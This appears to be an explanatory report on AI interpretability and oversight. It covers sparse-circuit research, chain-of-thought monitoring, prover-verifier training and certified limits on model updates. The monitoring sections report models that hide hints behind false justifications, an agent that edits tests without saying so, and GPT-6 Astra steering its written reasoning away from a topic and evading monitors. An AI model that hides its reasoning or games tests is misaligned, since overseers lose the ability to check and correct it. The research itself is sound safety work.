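Another circuit, which decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, let the researchers predict mistakes. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. The average is a poor way to count brackets because it falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives among 10. The researchers therefore expected the model to close long nested lists wrongly, and it did, even with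 the whole network active. They could also make it close a simple list wrongly by putting stray opening brackets in a comment before the list.

Long lists also caused errors in ordinary "dense" models of similar ability, which use nearly all their weights. A developer who had only tested short lists would have had no reason to expect these errors. But this circuit was harder to isolate. Its channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers simplified their description by leaving out other parts, which have another 1,217 connections. Interpreting each circuit took a researcher about a day.

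### What the sparsity costs

A sparse model reached the same accuracy on a task with a circuit about 16 times smaller than the circuit needed in a dense model that predicted code equally well. At least by this measure, the sparse models were easier to read at equal ability. A small circuit can still be hard to understand, and in the more complex tasks some concepts remained spread across several units.

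In a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues present this trade-off as a curve, and the loss of ability at each level of sparsity also depends on the size of the model. If the total number of weights grows while the number of nonzero weights stays the same, the model improves and its circuits shrink. The larger model has more possible places to put each connection, and fewer connections per unit. Training on more text also improved predictions, but it generally made the circuits larger.

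The computing required makes it hard to escape the trade-off by building bigger sparse models, as these results may seem to allow. A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. If the dense model cost $1 million to train, the sparse one would cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

Some of this is waste that better methods could reduce, such as units that stop contributing during training. Much of it comes from hardware. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, but a sparse model's few non-zero weights are scattered among zeros. Nvidia's H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks and about 60 trillion on other work. Gao and colleagues think even a chip designed for scattered weights could not be as fast, because it would need extra space for wiring. They expect that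 sparse models will probably never match the most capable dense ones. They had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

With a fixed budget, a language model readable in this way is much weaker. This result is specific to one method and current chips, so it doesn't show that every readable language model must be weak. But it puts the burden of proof on anyone who hopes to extend Rudin's argument from tabular data to text.

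Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to interpret an existing dense one. They trained the two side by side with small "bridges" that convert each layer's activations in one model into those of the other. They trained the models to predict well even when text passed through the early layers of one and the later layers of the other. The researchers then gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's activation for the type of quotation mark, and used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark.

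A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer models. The results are evidence that the two models represent some of the same facts in places that a bridge can match up, but the dense model might still use those facts differently.

### Do the circuits describe the original model?

A pruned circuit is useful to an auditor only if the full network does the task the same way. In February 2026, a researcher who had repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories argued that the full network often does the task differently. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks, though only some did on a third. The circuits also looked easy to interpret.

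The researcher then pruned a model for a nonsense task. After a phrase like "when Rita went home," the natural next word is "she", but the pruned model had to produce "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. A model trained on ordinary stories would not be expected to learn this, yet pruning found about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task needed about 10. Because there are so many parts to switch off, pruning can apparently create behaviour the original network never had.

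Some parts also behaved differently in the pruned network. One responded to men's names in the full network but to women's names in the pruned one. An attention head that concentrated on the name in the full network spread its attention evenly in the pruned one.

The most serious problem was that a circuit could be a poor guide to how the full model would behave. One task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". During pruning, the two people were always of opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed either by using the first person's sex or by reversing the second person's. When both people were the same sex, the full model still gave the right word an average probability of 81%. The researcher repeated the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs produced circuits that met the required standard. Many of these circuits gave the right word almost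 no probability when the sexes matched, so anyone relying on them would have expected the full model to fail in cases it usually handled well.

An important difference from OpenAI's experiments is that the replication switched parts off by setting their outputs to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. The researcher chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later acknowledged that using averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes for a task as easy as choosing a pronoun. The criticism concerned the pruning and left open whether sparse training is worthwhile.

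When Gao and colleagues removed a circuit and kept the rest of the network, performance on the task collapsed. This is evidence that the full network needs those parts, though it may use them in another way. The errors on long lists are stronger evidence, because the researchers predicted them from a circuit and then found them in the full network. No similar test supports most of the other circuits.

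Their paper also concedes that the circuits fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which researchers swap readings that are supposed to mean the same thing and check whether the output changes. The abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, claims the validation was done with "considerable rigor" and does not address the replication. One proposed remedy is to switch off random or deliberately awkward combinations of the parts outside a circuit, so that pruning cannot rely on one convenient combination.

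### Testing one weight at a time

Another way to avoid the problem is not to prune. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) changed one weight at a time and left the rest of the network intact. They also used text like each model's training data, since a weight that closes strings in one task may do something else elsewhere.

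For each weight, they ran the model with and without it and recorded the passages where the predictions changed most. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. One rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

To score a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. Suppose removing it completely raises the model's error by 100 units. If restoring it only where the rule applies brings the increase down to 10, the rule accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. They also ran the reverse test, restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply, which should recover little of the effect. Without this test, and a limit that the rule apply to no more than half the text, a rule such as "always" would score 100%. A weight passed if its rule accounted for at least 75%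 of the effect and the reverse test recovered no more than 25%.

The rules then had to work on text not used to write them. The stricter version of this test used ten separate samples and required the average score to be reliably high.

| Model | Non-zero weights that passed on one new sample | Passed reliably across ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the replication | 17.2% | 9.6% |
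| Dense model from the replication | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17% to 35% for the sparse models and 5% to 9% for the dense ones, figures that match the easier test. All the figures are lower on the harder test, but the sparse models' proportional advantage is much larger. About a quarter of the weights with the biggest effect on the sparse models' predictions passed the harder test.

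Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that weights fixed at zero are trivial to interpret, so the great majority of a sparse model's weights have an explanation. But about 99% of the weights in OpenAI's model are zero, so this would be true even if nobody could explain any of the non-zero weights. Of the non-zero weights they sampled, 85% did not reliably pass, which is a more informative figure.

Some of those weights may have a clear role that the method cannot express. The rules could refer only to nearby words, so a weight that matters whenever a sentence is about a person would fail. The pass rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

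A rule that passes identifies when a weight matters, but not what the weight does then. One unit in OpenAI's model responds to numbers and has nine non-zero input weights. The rules separate weights that matter for single digits from those that matter for two- or three-digit numbers, which is more detail than the label "number unit" would give. But they don't explain what the network then does with a three-digit number. And because the new samples came from the same kind of text as the old ones, a developer cannot yet assume that the rules would hold after a distribution shift.

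## Keeping a model's written reasoning readable

The most capable large language models write out much of their working in ordinary language before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or CoT. Nobody has yet trained a large language model whose weights people can read, but a developer who wants to know why a coding agent deleted a file can read what it wrote just beforehand, without tracing a circuit.

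People first got chains of thought by asking models to think out loud. Developers now train "reasoning models" to produce them, usually by reinforcement learning. The model writes its reasoning and then an answer, and it gets a reward if the answer is good. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that this reward doesn't depend directly on the reasoning. The reasoning may therefore contain things that training discourages in answers, such as a plan to cheat. They want developers to have automated monitors read the reasoning and flag suspicious passages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines a model's monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions.

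### Why hard tasks need text

A transformer processes each token through its layers in order. Each layer can use what the layers below it computed, for this token and earlier ones. Results from higher layers can reach lower ones only by being written out as a token, which the network then takes as new input.

Suppose a network has 80 layers, and a task needs 200 steps that each depend on the previous one and take at least one layer. The network cannot finish in one pass, so it has to write down an intermediate result at least twice. Reasoning short enough to fit in one pass needs no intermediate text. For example, Claude worked out that the animal that spins webs has eight legs without writing "spider".

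This argument shows that some of the reasoning must pass through the text, but not that people can understand it. A network could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because they first learned from human writing and still tend to use words as people do. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even though they don't need to. Monitors can make use of this tendency, but further training could remove it.

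### What the text leaves out

In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two reasoning models test questions with hints about the answers. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet on average mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications and left out the hint.

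Checking only whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint may make the reasoning look less faithful than it is. Exame also describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this test were faithful by other measures. For example, a model might see a hint that the answer is C, try C first, find that it solves the equation and stop. Its algebra would accurately record the calculation but wouldn't show why the model started with C.

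An admission of cheating in a model's written reasoning is therefore useful evidence, but reasoning that looks innocent is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. The bank had the same problem when it found no rule about neighbourhoods inside its network.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Suppose a coding agent can't get a program to pass its tests, and writes in its reasoning that it will change the tests instead. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader (another language model that scores the work) could read this and deduct points. The agent could then score higher by leaving the tests alone, or by changing them without writing that it will. If training leads to the second behaviour, the agent still changes the tests, but the developer can no longer see that plan in its written reasoning.

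OpenAI therefore avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to an announcement reposted in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*. In the same announcement, OpenAI admitted that graders had accidentally seen some of the reasoning during the training of released models. It corrected the rewards and found no clear evidence that monitorability had declined. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

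Graders can influence the reasoning even if they never see it. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers that look good may also make its reasoning look good. Hiding the reasoning also means that graders can't reward sound reasoning steps, and such rewards might make models reason more safely.

For this reason, Korbak and colleagues accept that a dramatic improvement in alignment could justify a small loss of monitorability. They ask developers to measure monitorability regularly, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), and consider them when deciding what to train and release. For example, if reasoning becomes less readable during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation about showing the reasoning to users, because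 complaints about embarrassing passages could push companies to train the reasoning to look safe.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases.

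### How researchers measure readability

The most direct test is to have a second model read the reasoning and answer a question about what the first model did. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 such evaluations across 24 environments and reported that monitoring the reasoning was far more effective than monitoring outputs alone.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of question in this suite. Testers may add a hint to a task and ask the monitor whether it changed the answer. They may set a maths problem that has only a few possible solutions and ask which steps the model took. Or they may ask about a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The score, called g-mean², combines two rates:

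g-mean² = share of real cases the monitor flags × share of other cases it clears

A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags work at random half the time scores 0.25.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easier method, in which a language model rates the written reasoning for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). This is a convenient way to notice reasoning turning into gibberish or getting too short. But a clear, complete argument would score well on both even if the model that wrote it had actually got its answer from a hint.

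Reading the reasoning can also make a monitor worse. In a simulated security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's account gives neither the number of cases nor an explanation. The institute warned that models from the same family may share blind spots, so the result may reflect this pair of models more than chains of thought in general.

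### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. The overview adds that these findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol.

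That caveat doesn't cover the whole decline, because the system card also reports lower monitorability in tests where nobody tried to make the model hide anything. Most of this drop came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some almost empty, that often left out what the monitor needed. When the researchers compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in three of the tests but remained in two others. In one of those two, changing a health question shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of the change.

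Astra's actions alone were somewhat easier for the monitor to interpret than Sol's, but when the monitor also had the models' reasoning, it generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

OpenAI also measured how well the models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Longer chains of reasoning are harder to control, so it is fairest to compare chains of similar length. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, testers asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window in its reasoning, then answered correctly.

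Models' poor control over their reasoning had been reassuring, because it suggested that they could not easily shape it for a reader. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported low control across frontier reasoning models. The card does not identify a cause for the change. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training put no significant direct grading pressure on the reasoning. If so, avoiding such pressure is not enough to prevent this kind of decline.

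Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. According to the system card, tests by the UK institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. Some of this may be a side effect of making models better. In its November 2026 study, OpenAI found that models that predict text more accurately after their initial training can do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over that reasoning. These two abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but OpenAI expects more intelligent models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

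According to the system card, OpenAI will not accept further decline past a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations.

### Training for text that people can check

Developers could try to train for readability instead of just protecting it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, took a model that solved school maths problems in writing and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

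Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier trained on correct and incorrect solutions, and learned to score how likely each was to be correct.
2. The prover trained in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convinced it.

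In the next round, a new verifier trained on a mixture that included the latest solutions, among them the incorrect ones that had fooled the previous verifier. The sneaky prover then had to make subtler errors, and the helpful prover had to write solutions that a stricter verifier would accept.

Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's compute, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover didn't get harder to fool over the rounds, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

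By the end of training, the helpful prover solved substantially more problems than it had at the start, and people could judge its solutions as well as before. But it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The method also needs problems with known answers, which are plentiful in school maths but much rarer in the work people would most like to check.

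A solution that is easy to check isn't necessarily a faithful explanation of how the model found the answer. In this experiment, the solution was also the chain of thought, so training on the verifier's score directly affected the reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues suggest separating the two. A model could then reason in any form and write a clear proof afterwards, which might reduce the loss of accuracy. Graders would see only the proof, but training on their scores might still affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

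*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a newer method that trains the reasoning itself without using a monitor to judge it. The method rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. For example, suppose a model approves half of all loan applications. Before reading its reasoning, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about each decision. If the reasoning lets the observer predict each decision with 90% confidence, the uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits, so the reasoning has supplied about 0.53 bits of information.

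The method improved monitorability in three test models whose reasoning had become less informative, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor. It should help most with chains of thought that are too short or vague. But it could also reward a false explanation that predicted the output. If the loan model cited low income before every refusal, its reasoning would score well even if it was rejecting people because of their address.

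### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

Writing intermediate results as text limits how much information a network can carry from one step to the next. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, whereas the activations at a single layer of a large model consist of thousands of numbers. Some experimental designs skip the token and feed these numbers back in as the next input. Others, called looped transformers, send the numbers through the same layers several times before producing a token.

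Looping gives a network more steps without adding weights. If the 80-layer network from the earlier example ran through its layers four times, it could take 320 steps before writing anything, enough to finish the 200-step task with no intermediate text. It would still have to write during tasks of more than 320 steps, so its developers would lose only part of the record. If a model fed its numbers back into itself indefinitely, it might never need to put its reasoning into words. Developers would then have to rely on its actions and on tools that read its internals, such as Anthropic's lens, which left most of the activity unexplained.

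Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers. OpenAI says in its system card that it is quite confident that changes in architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The changes may still have helped Astra do more without written reasoning, as some architectural changes did for models in the November study.

Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

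## Mathematical limits on how far a system may change

Developers who cannot read a network's weights or rely on its written reasoning may still be able to limit what it learns. Bounded adaptation is learning after release that stays within limits fixed beforehand. The running average that set a lift's door time was a simple case, because its makers could prove that the planned time would never exceed 30 seconds. Aircraft engineers have worked on much harder cases since the 1950s.

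### Autopilots that adjust themselves

An autopilot measures how fast an aircraft is turning, compares this with how fast it should be turning, and moves the control surfaces in proportion to the difference. The number that sets the proportion is called the gain. With a gain of 2, a difference of 3 degrees per second moves a surface by 6 degrees. The aircraft responds sluggishly if the gain is too low, and swings back and forth if the gain is so high that the autopilot overcorrects.

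The right gain depends on the aircraft's speed and altitude. According to lecture slides by Hovakimyan, an engineer at the University of Illinois, in the early 1950s no fixed gain was good enough for the whole range of speeds and altitudes. Designers could prepare a table of gains for different conditions or have the autopilot adjust its own gain in flight.

The X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three that flew, the X-15-3, carried a self-adjusting controller called the MH-96. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstructed its rule in 2008. The controller measured how much its own output was oscillating at about half a cycle per second, the frequency at which instability was likely to appear, and calculated:

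signal = size of the oscillation − permitted size

The controller lowered the gain when the signal was positive and raised it otherwise. The gain therefore stayed about as high as it could go without making the aircraft unstable, which gave quick responses at every altitude. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with fixed gains, especially during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest. But nobody had proved that the rule would keep the aircraft stable.

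### The X-15 crash of 1967

On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance slightly degraded the X-15-3's controls at 85,000 feet. The aircraft drifted off its heading, passed its peak altitude of 266,000 feet pointing 15 degrees to the right, and went into a spin at five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet but was then in an upside-down dive. The MH-96 began to oscillate, which prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke apart, and Adams was killed. A NASA paper, *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, reports that the accelerations had incapacitated him.

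Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight, representing the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two wing-mounted surfaces that controlled pitch and roll. The simulated aircraft drifted, left its planned path near the peak and began to spin, and its gain oscillated much as the real aircraft's had. They concluded that adjusting the gain could not save the aircraft because the failure had made it too different from the one the designers had assumed.

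A higher gain may not have been enough, because a surface that has lost 80% of its effect must move five times as far to produce the same correction. A correction that once took 10 degrees would take 50, but the surfaces in the simulation could move only 30.

The simulation is evidence that a failure of this kind could have caused the crash, but it doesn't establish that one did. Dydek and colleagues had no flight recordings and worked from a transcript of the radio conversation. They assumed the 80% figure. Their simulated aircraft also never recovered from the spin, whereas Adams did, probably because he used techniques the simulation left out.

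They then designed a replacement controller using theory developed since 1970. It compares the aircraft's motion with that of a mathematical model of a healthy aircraft and adjusts many settings to reduce the difference. It first subtracts the part of the difference caused by a control surface reaching its limit. Otherwise it would keep changing its settings to reduce a difference that no setting could correct.

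The replacement controller recovered from the same simulated failure. Dydek and colleagues claimed that with such a controller all the X-15 flights would have been safe "without a single exception". This claim is too strong, because they also say the simulation probably stops being accurate soon after the dive begins. The abstract of their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), is more cautious and describes how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

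### When the proof leaves something out

A proof of stability applies to engineers' equations, which never describe the whole aircraft. In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that adaptive controllers with such proofs could become unstable if the real machine had fast motions that the equations omitted, and that even a small, persistent disturbance could be enough to cause this.

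As a simplified example, suppose a controller pushes back with strength *k* against a steady wind, which leaves an error of 1/(1 + *k*). The controller raises *k* at a rate equal to the square of the error. The error shrinks but never reaches zero, so *k* never stops rising. If *k* starts at 0, it passes 10 after about 443 seconds. In the engineers' equations this is harmless, because a larger *k* only makes the error smaller. But suppose the engineers left out a lag in the hydraulics that makes the aircraft unstable once *k* exceeds 10. The aircraft will fly well for more than seven minutes and then start to oscillate.

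One remedy is projection. After each adjustment, the controller moves any setting that has left a fixed range back to the nearest value inside it. With a range of 0 to 5, *k* stops at 5 and the error never falls below one sixth. The engineers accept this small permanent error to protect against the drift.

The designers still have to choose the gain's range in advance. An 80% loss of effectiveness requires a fivefold increase in gain, which the controller could not have supplied if they had capped the gain at twice its normal value, even for corrections small enough for the surface to make. Proofs may also depend on how people use the aircraft. In *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky proved that their controller keeps an aircraft's motions bounded, provided that the commands change slowly enough.

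NASA later tested a neural network that learned in flight on a modified F-15, with one tail surface locked to imitate a failure. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 that learning generally improved the aircraft's pitch response, but that pilots tended to set off rolling oscillations as they tried to correct its course. Pilots adapt too, so a proof about only the controller and the aircraft would not have ruled out these oscillations.

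### Penalising change

A neural network has far more settings, or weights, than an autopilot, and engineers rarely know what range each weight should have. For a simple example with two weights, suppose a bank's program adds *w*₁ to an applicant's score for a steady job and *w*₂ for low debt, and approves anyone who scores at least 1. The weights are 0.8 and 0.6, so an applicant with a steady job and low debt scores 1.4. The bank wants to update the program on new data, but it must still approve applicants who have both.

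Ordinary fine-tuning might lose this behaviour through catastrophic forgetting. A well-known method called elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how much each weight matters to the old task and penalises changes to the important ones. Training then minimises

error on the new task + strength × sum of [importance × (new weight − old weight)²]

Suppose weights of (0.3, 0.5) fit the new data best, and the new error is the squared distance from that point. If the penalty is four times the squared distance from the old weights, the best compromise is a fifth of the way from the old weights to the weights that best fit the new data, at (0.7, 0.58). An applicant with both advantages then scores 1.28. With ten times as many new examples, the new error counts ten times as much, and the best compromise is about 71% of the way along, at roughly (0.44, 0.53). The same applicant then scores 0.97,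 and the program refuses them.

The penalty was the same in both cases. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) objects to EWC because a strong enough reward for change can override any fixed penalty. The bank could make the penalty stronger, but it would have to know in advance how strongly the new data will reward change.

### A region of permitted weights

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) replaces the penalty with a boundary. The developer first chooses a property and a threshold, such as at least 90% accuracy on the old task. An update method is safe if the updated model still meets the threshold whatever new data the update used, including data an attacker has chosen.

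The definition doesn't require the model to learn anything, so a method that never changes the weights counts as safe if the original model met the threshold. The aim is therefore to allow as much change as possible while still meeting the threshold.

The developer first looks for a certified region, a set of weight values for which a stated property has been proved to hold. The region must be connected and include the current weights. The developer can then train the network with any method. Whenever an update takes the weights outside the region, a program projects them back to the nearest point inside it, as in an adaptive flight controller.

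The bank can certify a box in which *w*₁ is between 0.6 and 1.0 and *w*₂ is between 0.4 and 0.8. The lowest score in the box for an applicant with both advantages is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so every setting in the box leads to approval.

| Update proposed by training | Score before projection | Weights after projection | Score after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.5) | 0.8, refused | (0.6, 0.5) | 1.1, approved |
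| (0.3, 0.9) | 1.2, approved | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.4, approved |

The projection prevents the update to (0.3, 0.5) from breaking the bank's rule, and the bank could know this without seeing the new data. But the projection also changes the update to (0.3, 0.9), which would have kept the rule anyway, so the program loses some of what it had learned with no gain in safety.

This happens because the box covers only some of the acceptable settings. If both weights must be between 0 and 1, half of all settings lead to approval for the applicant, and the box contains about a third of that half. No larger box centred on the current weights would be safe. A box of another shape might be more useful if the bank expects to change mainly *w*₁. For example, the bank could certify a range of 0.45 to 1.15 for *w*₁ and only 0.55 to 0.65 for *w*₂. This box has less than half the area but lets *w*₁ fall much further.

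When there are several tasks, the developer certifies a region for each and permits only the weights that lie in all of them. Suppose the bank also has to refuse applicants whose only advantage is a steady job, so *w*₁ must stay below 1. If the developer certifies this for *w*₁ between 0.5 and 0.9 and *w*₂ between 0.3 and 0.9, the overlap with the original box runs from 0.6 to 0.9 for *w*₁ and from 0.4 to 0.8 for *w*₂. The second requirement therefore removes a quarter of the original box. Adding a task can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it, so a system certified for many tasks may have almost no room left to learn.

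### Proving something about every setting in a box

Because nobody can test every combination of weights in a box, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which calculates each unit's lowest and highest possible values for any weights in the box. It starts from one test example and works through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the right answer is above the highest possible score for every wrong answer, every combination of weights in the box gets that example right. The share of test examples that pass this check is a lower bound on accuracy anywhere in the box. The calculation takes at most about four times as much computing as running the network normally.

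The bounds can be much wider than the true range of values. Suppose a unit's value is between 0.6 and 1.0, two later units both copy it, and the output subtracts one copy from the other. The output is always 0, but interval bound propagation treats the copies as if they could vary independently, so it gives bounds of −0.4 and 0.4. In a deep network, such overestimates build up from layer to layer. The method may then fail to certify a box in which every setting is acceptable, but it won't certify one that contains a failure on the test examples.

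A program finds a box by gradually widening it while penalising any fall below the threshold, then checks the result. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the boxes kept growing long after they stopped becoming more useful. The growth was in weights that hardly affected the output, while the weights needed for the next task stayed almost fixed. They therefore saved several boxes during the widening and certified each, so that later training could use the most suitable one.

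### How much room the regions left

In one set of experiments, a small network learned to recognise two handwritten digits and then had to learn two more without leaving its certified region. Its accuracy on the new pair averaged only 20%. The researchers then used a small sample of the new digits to estimate which weights the next task would need, left those weights room to change, and fixed the other 82.5%. Average accuracy rose to 73%. When they used only the old digits for this estimate, the best average was 39%. Results varied widely between runs in all these cases.

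A developer therefore doesn't need to foresee the future for the guarantee to hold, but may need to foresee it for the system to learn much. Similarly, the tower's owner could certify that her lifts will keep serving the third floor whatever they learn, but she would need some idea of what the next tenant will be like to leave the lifts enough room to learn something useful.

Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds with a certified region, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training. Calculating the region took about 13 of the 43 seconds. An earlier method with a similar guarantee took 70 seconds. When the researchers kept some old examples, they could recalculate the region around the latest weights. This often improved results considerably, because the network no longer had to stay near its starting point.

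Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also tested classifiers that detect hate speech or judge whether a message is positive, neutral or negative. Large models from OpenAI and other companies converted each text into a list of numbers, and a single layer of weights turned the list into a decision. The researchers obtained useful guarantees for the original task. On the new task, their classifiers sometimes did slightly worse than one updated with EWC and sometimes did as well or better. However, the researchers updated only the single layer, not the large models, so we can learn little from the experiments about how to certify updates to a language model itself.

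### SafeAdapt and the frozen lake

In reinforcement learning, a system that changes its behaviour also changes which situations it meets, so a certificate based on the situations the old system met might not cover those the new system meets. Anisimov and colleagues avoid this problem by listing every situation in which some available action is dangerous. Their method, SafeAdapt, certifies a box of weights (a range for each weight) within which the network chooses a safe action in all of those situations. They call this box a Rashomon set, although Rudin used the term for models with roughly equal accuracy.

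One test of SafeAdapt used Frozen Lake, a game in which a program must cross a grid of ice to a goal without falling into holes. The network gives each of four moves a probability and takes the most probable one. To find a box of weights, the training procedure needs a property it can improve gradually, so SafeAdapt uses the total probability of the safe moves. If two moves are safe and their total is above 2/3, at least one of them has a probability above 1/3. The unsafe moves share less than 1/3, so the network will choose a safe one. In general, with *M* safe moves, the total must exceed *M*/(1 + *M*) to guarantee a safe choice.

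If the total is below the threshold, the network may choose either a safe or an unsafe move. Suppose two safe moves score 0.45 and 0.15 and an unsafe one scores 0.40. The network chooses a safe move. If the scores change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the network chooses the unsafe move. A developer who trained the network only to increase the total could therefore make it less safe, unless the total stayed above the threshold.

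After learning one lake, the network trained on another with holes in different places. The researchers then put it back on the old lake.

| Grid and method | Dangerous positions handled safely, old lake | Safe journeys, old lake | Reached the goal, new lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, no limit | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| 4 × 4, EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| 4 × 4, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 × 8, no limit | 49% | 0% | 100% |
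| 8 × 8, EWC | 79% | 12% | 100% |
| 8 × 8, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 88% |

EWC kept the network safe in 94% of the dangerous positions on the small lake, but only 60% of journeys were safe, because one bad move can end a journey. Anisimov and colleagues list only one strength for the EWC penalty, so a stronger penalty might have done better, though still without a guarantee. SafeAdapt's 88% on the larger lake is consistent with seven successes in eight runs, so the apparent drop in performance from the guarantee may come from a single failure.

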